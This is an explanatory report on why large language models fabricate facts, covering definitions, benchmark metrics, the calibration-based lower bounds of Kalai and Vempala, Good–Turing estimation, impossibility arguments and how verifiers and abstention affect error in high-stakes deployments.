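# Designing high-stakes AI deployments when some model fabrication cannot be removed

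## What is fabrication, and what would a floor under it be?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is made up. In this report, fabrication means a specific, plausible and false statement that a model produces. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination". Fabrication has become less common as models have improved, but it has not gone away. This raises the question of whether it has a floor, a rate below which it cannot fall, and what exactly that floor would apply to.

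Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example of fabrication in their Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly without searching the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". No model declined to answer or asked where the user had come across the letters, as a reliable human assistant would have done.

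### From next-word prediction to a chatbot's answer

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a number to every possible string of words, and the numbers add up to one. The probability of a whole text breaks down into a chain of next-word probabilities:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a model that scores whole documents and a model that predicts the next word are therefore the same mathematical object. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To produce text, the software picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "PGGB stands for", thousands of continuations look like the expansion of an acronym. Unless the model gives most of the probability to the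 right one, or to an admission of ignorance, the software will probably pick a wrong one.

Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to make a huge body of text as probable as possible. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The model gets only positive examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), explains. This stage produces a base model. Post-training covers everything afterwards, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and it often also aims to reduce false statements. The three PGGB answers came from post-trained models.

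Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events occur. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who announces the annual average every morning is also calibrated, but her forecasts are useless. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to the pieces of information a language model generates. A calibrated model should generate each piece about as often as it appears in the kind of text the model learned from. This is agreement with text rather than with the truth, and their theorem shows that under certain conditions it forces a base model to fabricate at a rate that can be estimated. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, while post-training can weaken it. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and clearly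 less so afterwards.

### Errors that resemble fabrication

Models produce false sentences for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Training data contain conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a model may repeat. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the Nature paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify these copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training already removes some of them. Cleaner data would remove more, but it would not end fabrication, because the theorem holds even when every training sentence is true.

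Reasoning slips are different again, since the question already contains everything needed to answer it. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. A better model can fix this kind of error because a rule determines the answer. A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact that no rule or pattern predicts, so a model cannot work it out if it was not in its training data. The theory of unavoidable fabrication is about arbitrary facts like this. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model should get rule-governed facts wrong.

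Errors from outdated knowledge form a third group. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, describes a model whose training data end in September 2023. A user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is false but consistent with the model's training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as hallucination. It does count a description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, because nothing in the training data could have supported it.

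Researchers do not agree on where to draw these lines. *HalluScore* (2026), another benchmark, counts a wrong answer as an error but not as a hallucination if the model expressed uncertainty. Bang and colleagues' test depends on what the training data contained, which outsiders can rarely inspect. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues avoid having to choose a definition by proving their results for an abstract set of errors. Most benchmarks only compare answers with a key, which cannot show whether a wrong answer was invented, copied or out of date. Their error rates are therefore better read as an upper bound on fabrication than as a measurement of it. Whoever has to choose a remedy for a mistake needs to know its origin, even though the origin makes no difference to a patient who receives the wrong dose.

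How easily an error can be caught also depends on what the answer has to agree with. A model answering from memory draws only on what training left in its parameters, while a model answering from a document must match the text it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. Anyone with the article can catch that error. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why such errors must occur, since a checker can compare the output with the source and discard whatever conflicts with it. Bang and colleagues note that the evidence supporting an answer from memory could be anywhere in the training data.

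When a model works from a document, a true statement can still be an error. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but fails the task, as a contract summary would if it gave the usual notice period instead of the one in the contract. Several pairs of terms describe this contrast (open- and closed-domain, extrinsic and intrinsic, factuality and faithfulness), but papers use them inconsistently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates "intrinsic" hallucination with a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. That would be "extrinsic" by Bang and colleagues' definitions, so "from memory" and "from a document" are safer terms.

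### Counting errors when a model can decline

A model need not answer every question. Abstention means declining, for instance with "I don't know", and once it is possible a single accuracy figure no longer describes the results. Suppose a model receives 100 questions:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 20 |
| Declined | 20 |

The model answers 80 of the 100 questions, so its coverage is 80%. It gets 20 wrong, which is 20% of all questions but 25% of the answers it gives. This second figure is its selective error. Selective error is the error rate users see in the answers they receive, but it means little without coverage, because a model could reach a selective error of zero by answering one easy question and declining the other 99.

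A fourth figure is widely circulated and easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions that models must answer from memory, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. In the table above, that is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer, not the chance that an answer it gives is wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates in the 2025 results, 26%, but got only 16% of questions right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, more than it got right.

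The best models score much better in the autumn 2026 results, which use a revised question set. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon with a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 54. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. A reader who took the 11% for the share of wrong answers would overstate that share by a factor of about two. Misreading Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% in the same way would hide how unreliable its answers were.

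### Three places where a floor might lie

A floor is a lower bound on the rate of fabrication, and how high it is matters more than whether it exists. Kalai and Vempala remark that any model which gives every string some positive probability will fabricate sometimes. If "sometimes" means once in a billion answers, no hospital needs to plan for it. A measured error rate records how one system did on one set of questions. The next system may do better, so the measured rate is not a floor.

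The proven floors most relevant here apply to text sampled freely from a base model, which is the model produced by pretraining, before any further training. Users of commercial chatbots almost always see answers from a post-trained model instead. That model may have learned to decline, and its probabilities may no longer be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires, so a floor for it would need a separate argument.

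A deployment can include other parts besides the model. A retrieval system may fetch documents when a question arrives, for the model to use in its answer. A verifier, which can be a program, a second model or a person, may check the output before anyone uses it. The error that matters is then the residual error, meaning the fabrications that still reach the user or cause an action after every safeguard has run. Take the 100 questions again, and suppose that a verifier blocks 15 of the 20 wrong answers and lets all 60 right ones through. The user receives 65 answers, of which 5 (just under 8%) are wrong, even though the model is unchanged. Real verifiers also block some right answers, and a bad document can introduce errors that the model would not have made alone, so the system's error rate is not necessarily lower than the model's.

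Some published figures come closer than others to measuring a whole deployed system. In 2025 OpenAI tested its models on ChatGPT production traffic with web browsing switched on. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The figures for the older o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. These figures cover a model and its search tool, but not any checks that a hospital or law firm might add. The lower rates for gpt-5-thinking show that o3's rates were not a floor.

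Much of the public confusion about "inevitable" hallucination comes from applying a result about base models to whole systems. Kalai and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". OpenAI's accompanying summary lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, with the correction "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The German technology site heise nevertheless reported, in *OpenAI Paper*, that according to the summary hallucinations cannot be avoided, though the article's last lines mention that models could hold back. Illinois Tech's library guide *hallucinations are inherent to ai* cites the preprint to support the statement that hallucinations are inevitable. The researchers bear some of the blame, because they called the original paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. There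 is a separate dispute over whether some other argument makes fabrication unavoidable for every system.

### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes when its errors are damaging, hard to notice or hard to reverse. The same rate of fabrication can be a nuisance in one setting and a danger in another. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with an invented elevator capacity limit. They add that overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. An error rate that counts all wrong answers equally does not reflect these differences.

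Fluency makes errors hard to notice. Early language models often produced obvious nonsense, as Alansari and Luqman observe, but a current model's false sentences read just like its true ones. Kalai and Vempala cite lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases they had believed were real.

Whether an error can be reversed depends on what happens after the model answers. A wrong date in a draft takes a minute to correct if somebody spots it. Once a patient has taken the wrong dose, or a software agent has sent a payment to the wrong account, finding the error may not help. A check is therefore most useful before the action.

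## Why does a calibrated model fabricate facts it has rarely seen?

Theorists have proved a minimum rate at which base models fabricate, using an older result about sampling. That result is a method for estimating how much of a source a sample has missed, using only the sample. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while working on the German Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

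### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a training set consists of ten sentences, each giving a person's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three come from the obituaries of three different people. The missing mass is the probability that an eleventh sentence from the same source gives a birthday that is not on the list. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of examples, which here is 3/10, or 30%. This fraction is called the singleton rate or, in some papers, the monofact rate.

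We can see why this works by shuffling the ten sentences, so that each is equally likely to come last. The last sentence adds a new birthday only if no other sentence gives the same birthday, which is true of three of the ten. The tenth sentence therefore had a 30% chance of adding a new birthday, and the eleventh should have about the same chance. The argument does not depend on how many birthdays exist or how often the source mentions each one.

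Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks as the number of examples grows. Kalai and Vempala use a bound from earlier work that puts the estimate within about 7.3/√n of the true missing mass with 99% probability, where n is the number of examples. For a million examples, that is about 0.7 percentage points.

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. Three of the five people on the toy list (60%) appear once, but the singleton rate is 30%. That 30% is an estimate for people who are not on the list. A model could still perfectly memorise the obituaries of the three people who appear once.

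A fact can appear only once even in a training set that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers work hard to remove duplicates, and that documents such as minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They add that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. The singleton rate can still fall as the dataset grows, because repeated mentions of well-known facts add to its denominator.

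### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala apply this estimate to a simplified base model. The model trains on n documents drawn independently from a fixed source, then generates text without a prompt. Each document contains at most one "factoid", their word for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but if a model made up sentences like this one, nearly all of them would be false.

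The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so the training data do not reveal which unseen statements are true.
- The training data contain no errors.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths.
- All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and the source would be expected to produce each of them equally often.

Because this framework assumes error-free data, it uses "fact" narrowly to mean any statement that the source can produce, and everything else counts as hallucination (Das and Srivastava, 2026, in *Innovation*).

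Kalai and Vempala call the equal-likelihood assumption the most important one. They also prove a version that allows moderate differences between unseen statements, but its bound is weaker. Without the part about equal frequency, one of the correction terms grows with the training set, and the floor disappears once the set is large enough. Das and Srivastava prove a floor without that part, but it equals the missing mass divided by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts, that floor is only about a millionth of the missing mass.

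Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely also leaves a model almost no chance of being right about anything new. That is reasonable for a stranger's lunch but not for science, where existing evidence makes some untested ideas more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assume that some unseen statements have an intermediate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model can expect one discovery for every fabrication among those statements. They also trained models on materials science and genomics data with different singleton rates, and the models trained on more singletons made more correct discoveries. In fields where evidence favors some untested ideas over others, some of the output that the original theorem counts as fabrication would turn out to be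 true.

### Miscalibration and the bound

Kalai and Vempala define calibration by grouping all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average probability with which the source produces the group's statements. Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 6% each, and the source produces them with probabilities of 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%. The average is 6%, so the model is calibrated on this group even though it is wrong about four of the five probabilities.

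Miscalibration measures the departure from this ideal on a scale from 0 to 1. It is half the sum, over all groups, of the gap between the model's total probability for a group and the source's. (The theorem uses somewhat broader groups, which put statements of similar probability together.) Miscalibration is zero for a perfect copy of the source, and also for a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability, true or false. A model that only repeats its training sentences never fabricates, but it is miscalibrated. If the missing mass in the birthday example is 30%, such a model gives listed birthdays 100% of its probability while the source gives them 70%, so its miscalibration is at least 30%.

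With at least 99% probability, the theorem then guarantees that

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term on the right, the sparsity term, is small when truths are rare among plausible statements. The last term covers the error in the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose half of the training examples are singletons, a million falsehoods exist for every truth, n is one million and the model is perfectly calibrated. The floor is then 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. This fits Kalai and Vempala's own example. They suppose that half of all posts about who ate what and where occur exactly once, and conclude that a calibrated model would fabricate about half of the sentences it generates of this kind.

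The same formula doesn't give a useful floor for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates, so the sparsity term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the floor is above zero only if more than 82% of the examples are singletons. Birthdays also violate strict equal likelihood, since learning one person's date rules out 364 other statements. The 2025 theorem handles both problems.

### Why the bound holds

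Kalai and Vempala begin their proof by fixing the training data, and with them the model, and then drawing a world at random from those that could have produced the data. This reverses the usual order, in which the world comes first and produces the data. The probabilities stay the same, but the reversal makes it obvious that the model cannot depend on anything the data leave open. The rest of the argument has four steps.

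1. The source gives some probability to facts that are missing from the training data. By the Good–Turing estimate, this is close to the singleton rate.
2. A calibrated model gives nearly the same probability to unseen statements, because its probabilities are averages of the source's. Averaging can move probability from unseen statements to seen ones only within a group, and there are too few seen statements to absorb much of it. A miscalibrated model can move more, which is why the bound subtracts miscalibration.
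3. Hardly any of this probability falls on truths. Each unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, so it makes no difference which ones the model favours. Das and Srivastava describe the choice as one between scattering and spiking. A model that scatters its probability over many unseen statements puts nearly all of it on falsehoods, and a model that concentrates on one statement has almost certainly picked a false one.
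4. What remains is fabrication. The previous two steps limit the losses only on average, and turning an average into a 99% guarantee multiplies the sparsity term. This is where the factor of 300 comes from.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that, in general, no proof from the same assumptions can establish a much higher floor on the fabrication rate. Their counterexample is an artificial model that memorises every fact in the training data. It produces a random unseen statement at a rate equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorised fact the rest of the time. It would be a terrible language model, but with high probability it is almost perfectly calibrated, and it never fabricates more often than the singleton rate.

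### Using a generator as a judge

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts. In the 2025 preprint and the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result that covers any division of plausible responses into valid ones and errors. It connects writing text to the simpler task of deciding whether a given response is valid.

Any language model can do this simpler task. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid responses. The program accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The test set is half valid text from the source and half errors picked uniformly at random. If err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is the share of "is it valid?" decisions that the program gets wrong, then

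err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ, a simple form of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to responses above the threshold and the total probability the source assigns to them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, which sets the threshold at 0.1%, and the program wrongly accepts 50 of them. Each error makes up 0.05% of the test set, so these 50 make up 2.5%. The program accepts only responses to which the model gives a probability above 0.1%, so the model generates these 50 errors more than 5% of the time, which is more than twice their share of the test set.

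The program can also wrongly reject valid responses. Suppose the rejected responses make up 15% of the source's text, and therefore 7.5% of the test set. If δ is zero, the model also puts 15% of its probability below the threshold. Valid responses can account for at most 1 percentage point of this, since there are only ten of them with at most 0.1% each. The other 14 points or more must be errors. Adding the two parts gives a generative error rate of at least 19%, which is twice the program's 10% error rate, minus the 1% given by |V|/|E|.

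In a talk on this work, Vempala said that his summary of the result, roughly "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate", could not be quite right. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never fabricates, even though it does not distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. It escapes the bound because it is badly miscalibrated, which makes the bound's miscalibration term, δ, large.

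The reduction is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. When nothing in the data separates valid responses from errors, as with unseen birthdays, a classifier does no better than chance. With err_iiv at one half, the bound approaches 100%. When a pattern exists, the model may be too crude to capture it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which choose each word from the previous two and were standard in the 1980s and 1990s. They cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles it is further back. On an even mix of the two cases, a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence as context does not have this limit.

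### Why ordinary training makes the calibration term small

All these bounds subtract miscalibration, so they matter only if base models are close to calibrated. The main reason to expect that they are is that pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each piece of real text.

Suppose 70% of real text lies above the threshold in the "is it valid?" test, but the model gives that region only 60% of its probability. Multiplying the region's probabilities by about 1.56 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one raises the region's share to 70%. This makes real text more probable on average, which lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this kind of adjustment. If δ is not zero, a simple change would improve the model, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

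This argument requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is close to calibrated if and only if no simple smooth adjustment of its outputs would noticeably reduce its loss. They also give the example of logistic regression, which can reach the lowest cross-entropy its fixed S-shaped curve allows and still be badly miscalibrated. A large neural network can represent many more adjustments. The loss must also be low on new text, not only on the training examples. This is more plausible for language models trained on huge datasets than for older image classifiers that memorised small ones. Błasiok and colleagues present the step from their theorem to real networks as a heuristic, not a proof.

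Measurements mostly support the heuristic. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In base models that answered in a word or a sentence, confidence matched accuracy well. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. These tests measure calibration on questions with known answers, which differs from the miscalibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their quantity is impractical to compute for many models. δ is easier to check, since an auditor can compare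 how often training text and generated text exceed the threshold.

A model can have a low loss and still rarely fabricate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like a normal language model. It fabricates less than 1% of the time, and its loss is higher by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small compared with the information in a long document. Further training would remove the "yay" outputs, because shifting probability from "yay" to real text reduces the loss. The pressure to fabricate therefore comes from continuing to optimise prediction, and a developer can optimise something else afterwards. Vempala said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce the fabrication rate to zero.

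### Questions and "I don't know"

People rarely use a chatbot without a prompt, so the newer theorem includes questions. Each question has a probability of being asked, a set of possible answers and one correct answer, which is chosen at random and independently of the correct answers to other questions. The training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes says "I don't know", and both responses count as valid. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, however many times it responds "I don't know".

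A calibrated model copies how often the writers of its training text admitted ignorance. If 30% of the training responses to a certain kind of question are "I don't know", the model declines about 30% of such questions. The writers' gaps in knowledge need not match the model's, so even many admissions of ignorance in the text will not necessarily teach it to admit its own. For example, an obituary writer knows the subject's birthday, and a model that has learned the style of obituaries will state a date with the same assurance for a person it has never encountered.

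The key step in Kalai and colleagues' proof is to treat answers missing from the training data as if they were drawn after training, which is possible because the trained model cannot depend on them. The "is it valid?" program will then be wrong half the time on average on those questions, whatever rule it follows. Its total error is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of two in the general result raises the lower bound on the model's own error to about the full missing mass.

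Their matching construction is also more realistic than the earlier one. The algorithm memorises the answers it has seen and reproduces how the source responds to those questions. On unseen questions, it declines to answer as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated as measured by δ, but still fabricates at close to the singleton rate. All its errors are on questions for which it has seen no answer.

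### The birthday calculation

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Because DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model, this example illustrates the problem but does not test the theorem.

For birthdays in a fixed format, each question has 364 wrong answers. With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, the published bound is

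err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with at least 99% probability. The 2 in the second term counts the valid responses, which are the correct date and "I don't know". The third term covers bad luck in sampling, including the risk that one unseen question happens to be a very common one. For a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0), the formula gives the following floors. The last column shows the highest fabrication rate that the matching construction could have, also with 99% probability.

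| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Floor for a calibrated base model | Upper limit for the matching construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

N is the number of examples of the relevant kind of fact, so a model trained on trillions of words may have a much smaller N for birthdays. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the floor disappears.

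In the best-known summary of the theory, from the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The formula guarantees less than that, about 8% with a million examples and about 19.5% even with unlimited data. Much of the gap at a million examples comes from conservative inequalities in the proof, so 20% remains a sensible rough estimate for a calibrated base model, though not a proven minimum.

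Reading "20% of birthday facts" as a share of people rather than of training examples can cause a larger error. If the training data covers 100 people, 20 of whom appear once and 80 of whom appear ten times each, singletons make up 20% of the people but only 20 of the 820 examples, a singleton rate of 2.4%. Counting people would overstate the estimate by a factor of about eight.

The rate also depends on which questions people ask. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, so Einstein comes up far more often than a retired plumber. A records office that asks mainly about private individuals would see far more errors from the same model. The rate's denominator also includes declined questions. If a model declined half of all questions and fabricated answers to 20% of all questions, its selective error, the share of its answers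 that are fabricated, would be 40%.

The floor on the fabrication rate falls by one percentage point for each percentage point increase in δ. In this example, the floor reaches zero at a δ of 0.2, and post-training can raise δ that high.

Kalai and colleagues say that realistic conditions, such as errors in the training data, may well make the true rate higher than the bound. Kalai and Vempala were more cautious in the original paper, where they allowed that some features of the real world might lower the minimum rate. For instance, documents that contain several facts could make models less likely to fabricate. The birthday figures are therefore best treated as results about an idealised model, and experiments are needed to show how closely real models match them.

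### Capitals, arithmetic and citations

Kalai and Vempala show that their bound applies separately to each type of fact, so the same base model can have a high floor on fabrication for details from obituaries and none for capital cities. Every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the formula gives no positive floor. The matching construction gives a calibrated model that almost never fabricates when the singleton rate is zero and there are enough examples, a result that a zero floor alone would not predict. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

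Arithmetic falls outside the theorem because it follows rules. Uzunoglu and colleagues give the example of 2.345754 < 8.754. It has probably never appeared in any training set, but anyone who understands decimals can tell it is true. Unseen statements about numbers are therefore not equally likely to be true, and a good enough classifier can separate the true ones from the false.

Citations are the hardest case for the theory, because models became notorious for inventing them. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and none gave the right year. But the theory gives no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent references to well-known works. Academics want people to find their work, and a typical paper appears on its author's website and CV, in several indexes and in the reference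 lists of other papers, so the singleton rate for publications should be low, except for very recent work.

Both papers conclude that invented citations must have other causes. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model has to store millions of references in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. Kalai and colleagues say a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, developers could prevent many of these fabrications by having the model look up references in a database, even one built only from its training data.

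## Is fabrication unavoidable for every system, or only for some?

The floors described so far apply to calibrated base models, and a developer can give up calibration. But other researchers argue that every language model must sometimes be wrong, whatever its training or design. Their arguments draw on the theory of computation, auction theory and limits on memory. Each depends on assumptions about what a system may do and what counts as an error, and a hospital or law firm may be able to avoid those assumptions.

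### A truth built to contradict every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broadest claim, that hallucination is inevitable for every language model, regardless of architecture, training data or prompts. They replace the real world with a "formal world" in which a function f gives exactly one correct output for each input. This function can be any function that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

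Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all the models and all the possible questions, and write down every answer. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the list might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
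| Model B | no | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

We choose the correct answers so that they differ from Model A's answer to question 1, Model B's answer to question 2 and Model C's answer to question 3. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. This also works for an infinite list, as long as a program can produce the list. If answers can be any text, we can instead make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of all the first n models, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its errors by checking its own answers.

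Later papers repeat and extend the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination inevitable for any learning system in "open-ended domains". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) covers models that spread probability over several answers. Its proof takes each model's most probable answer to one question and defines every other answer as correct.

The proofs are valid, but the truth they use, a function f, depends on which models are on the list. Facts about the world don't change in this way, and the capital of France stays the same when somebody trains a new model. For every list of models, there is an f that they all get wrong, but it does not follow that every possible model would get that f wrong, because a program outside the list computes it.

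Xu and colleagues also give more realistic examples of problems that need more computation than a model can perform. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. At a length of 40, there are more than a trillion strings, and each extra letter doubles the number. A model cannot finish this task, but it could respond that it can't. Kalai and colleagues accept such responses to hard computations. For example, they count "I don't know" as valid when a model is asked to decrypt a message that it has no practical means of decrypting.

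Xu and colleagues limit their claim in two ways. Their main theorem covers models that learn only from examples of inputs and outputs. They call it "inapplicable" to models that also consult a database or search engine, although they consider it an open problem whether this approach scales to real tasks. They also note that a model that never answers does not hallucinate. They advise against letting language models make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as knowledge bases and human control, and people who reject the word "inevitable" could accept that advice too.

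### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because that program would be a model that never errs on it. But they argue that the result has no bearing on practical problems, because it depends on how many questions a model gets wrong, not on how often people ask them.

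Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that gets the first 30 questions right and every later one wrong is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a query is one of them is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a developer can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given a suitable algorithm, enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long the inputs will be. Their theorem is general because it assumes nothing about the structure of the truth, but this also makes the data requirement hard to meet. If the truth may have no pattern, a model can only get an answer from its data, so the data must cover nearly every question users are likely to ask.

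This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which concerns facts missing from the training data. When a model invents a stranger's birthday, missing data is a better explanation than the diagonal argument, which gives no reason to expect any particular error rate. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that what error rate counts as negligible depends on the application.

### Competition inside a model

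Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the problem in how a model combines the contributions of its parts. The paper treats the production of an answer as an auction in which components of the network bid for influence. Ideally, four things would be true:

- The components report their information truthfully.
- The answer is no more confident than their contributions justify.
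- Every relevant component takes part.
- The answer is the best that the model's knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that when the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining their contributions can achieve all four. The proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which limits what auctions and similar mechanisms can do when participants have private information. One related result covers components that give conflicting probabilities, and another covers how a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds up its internal signals.

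Karpowicz describes a user who asks about the outcome of diplomatic talks between two countries in February 2025. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not about the result. An answer that announces a 15% cut in tariffs is a fabrication. The model could instead answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. This is true and uses all the available information, but Karpowicz says users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. Most hospitals would consider that a minor drawback.

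Karpowicz's theorems are about excess confidence, and an overconfident answer can still be true, so the theorems do not establish a minimum rate of false answers. In the transformer version, the size of the excess depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, even though the output stays the same. Despite the paper's title, Karpowicz writes that the results are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail".

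### How much can an error-free system answer?

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every system must fabricate. Their system consists of a question-answer database and a calculator. It can answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and responds "I don't know" to anything outside its range. If the database is correct, the system never fabricates. The statistical bounds do not rule out such a system, because it is badly miscalibrated.

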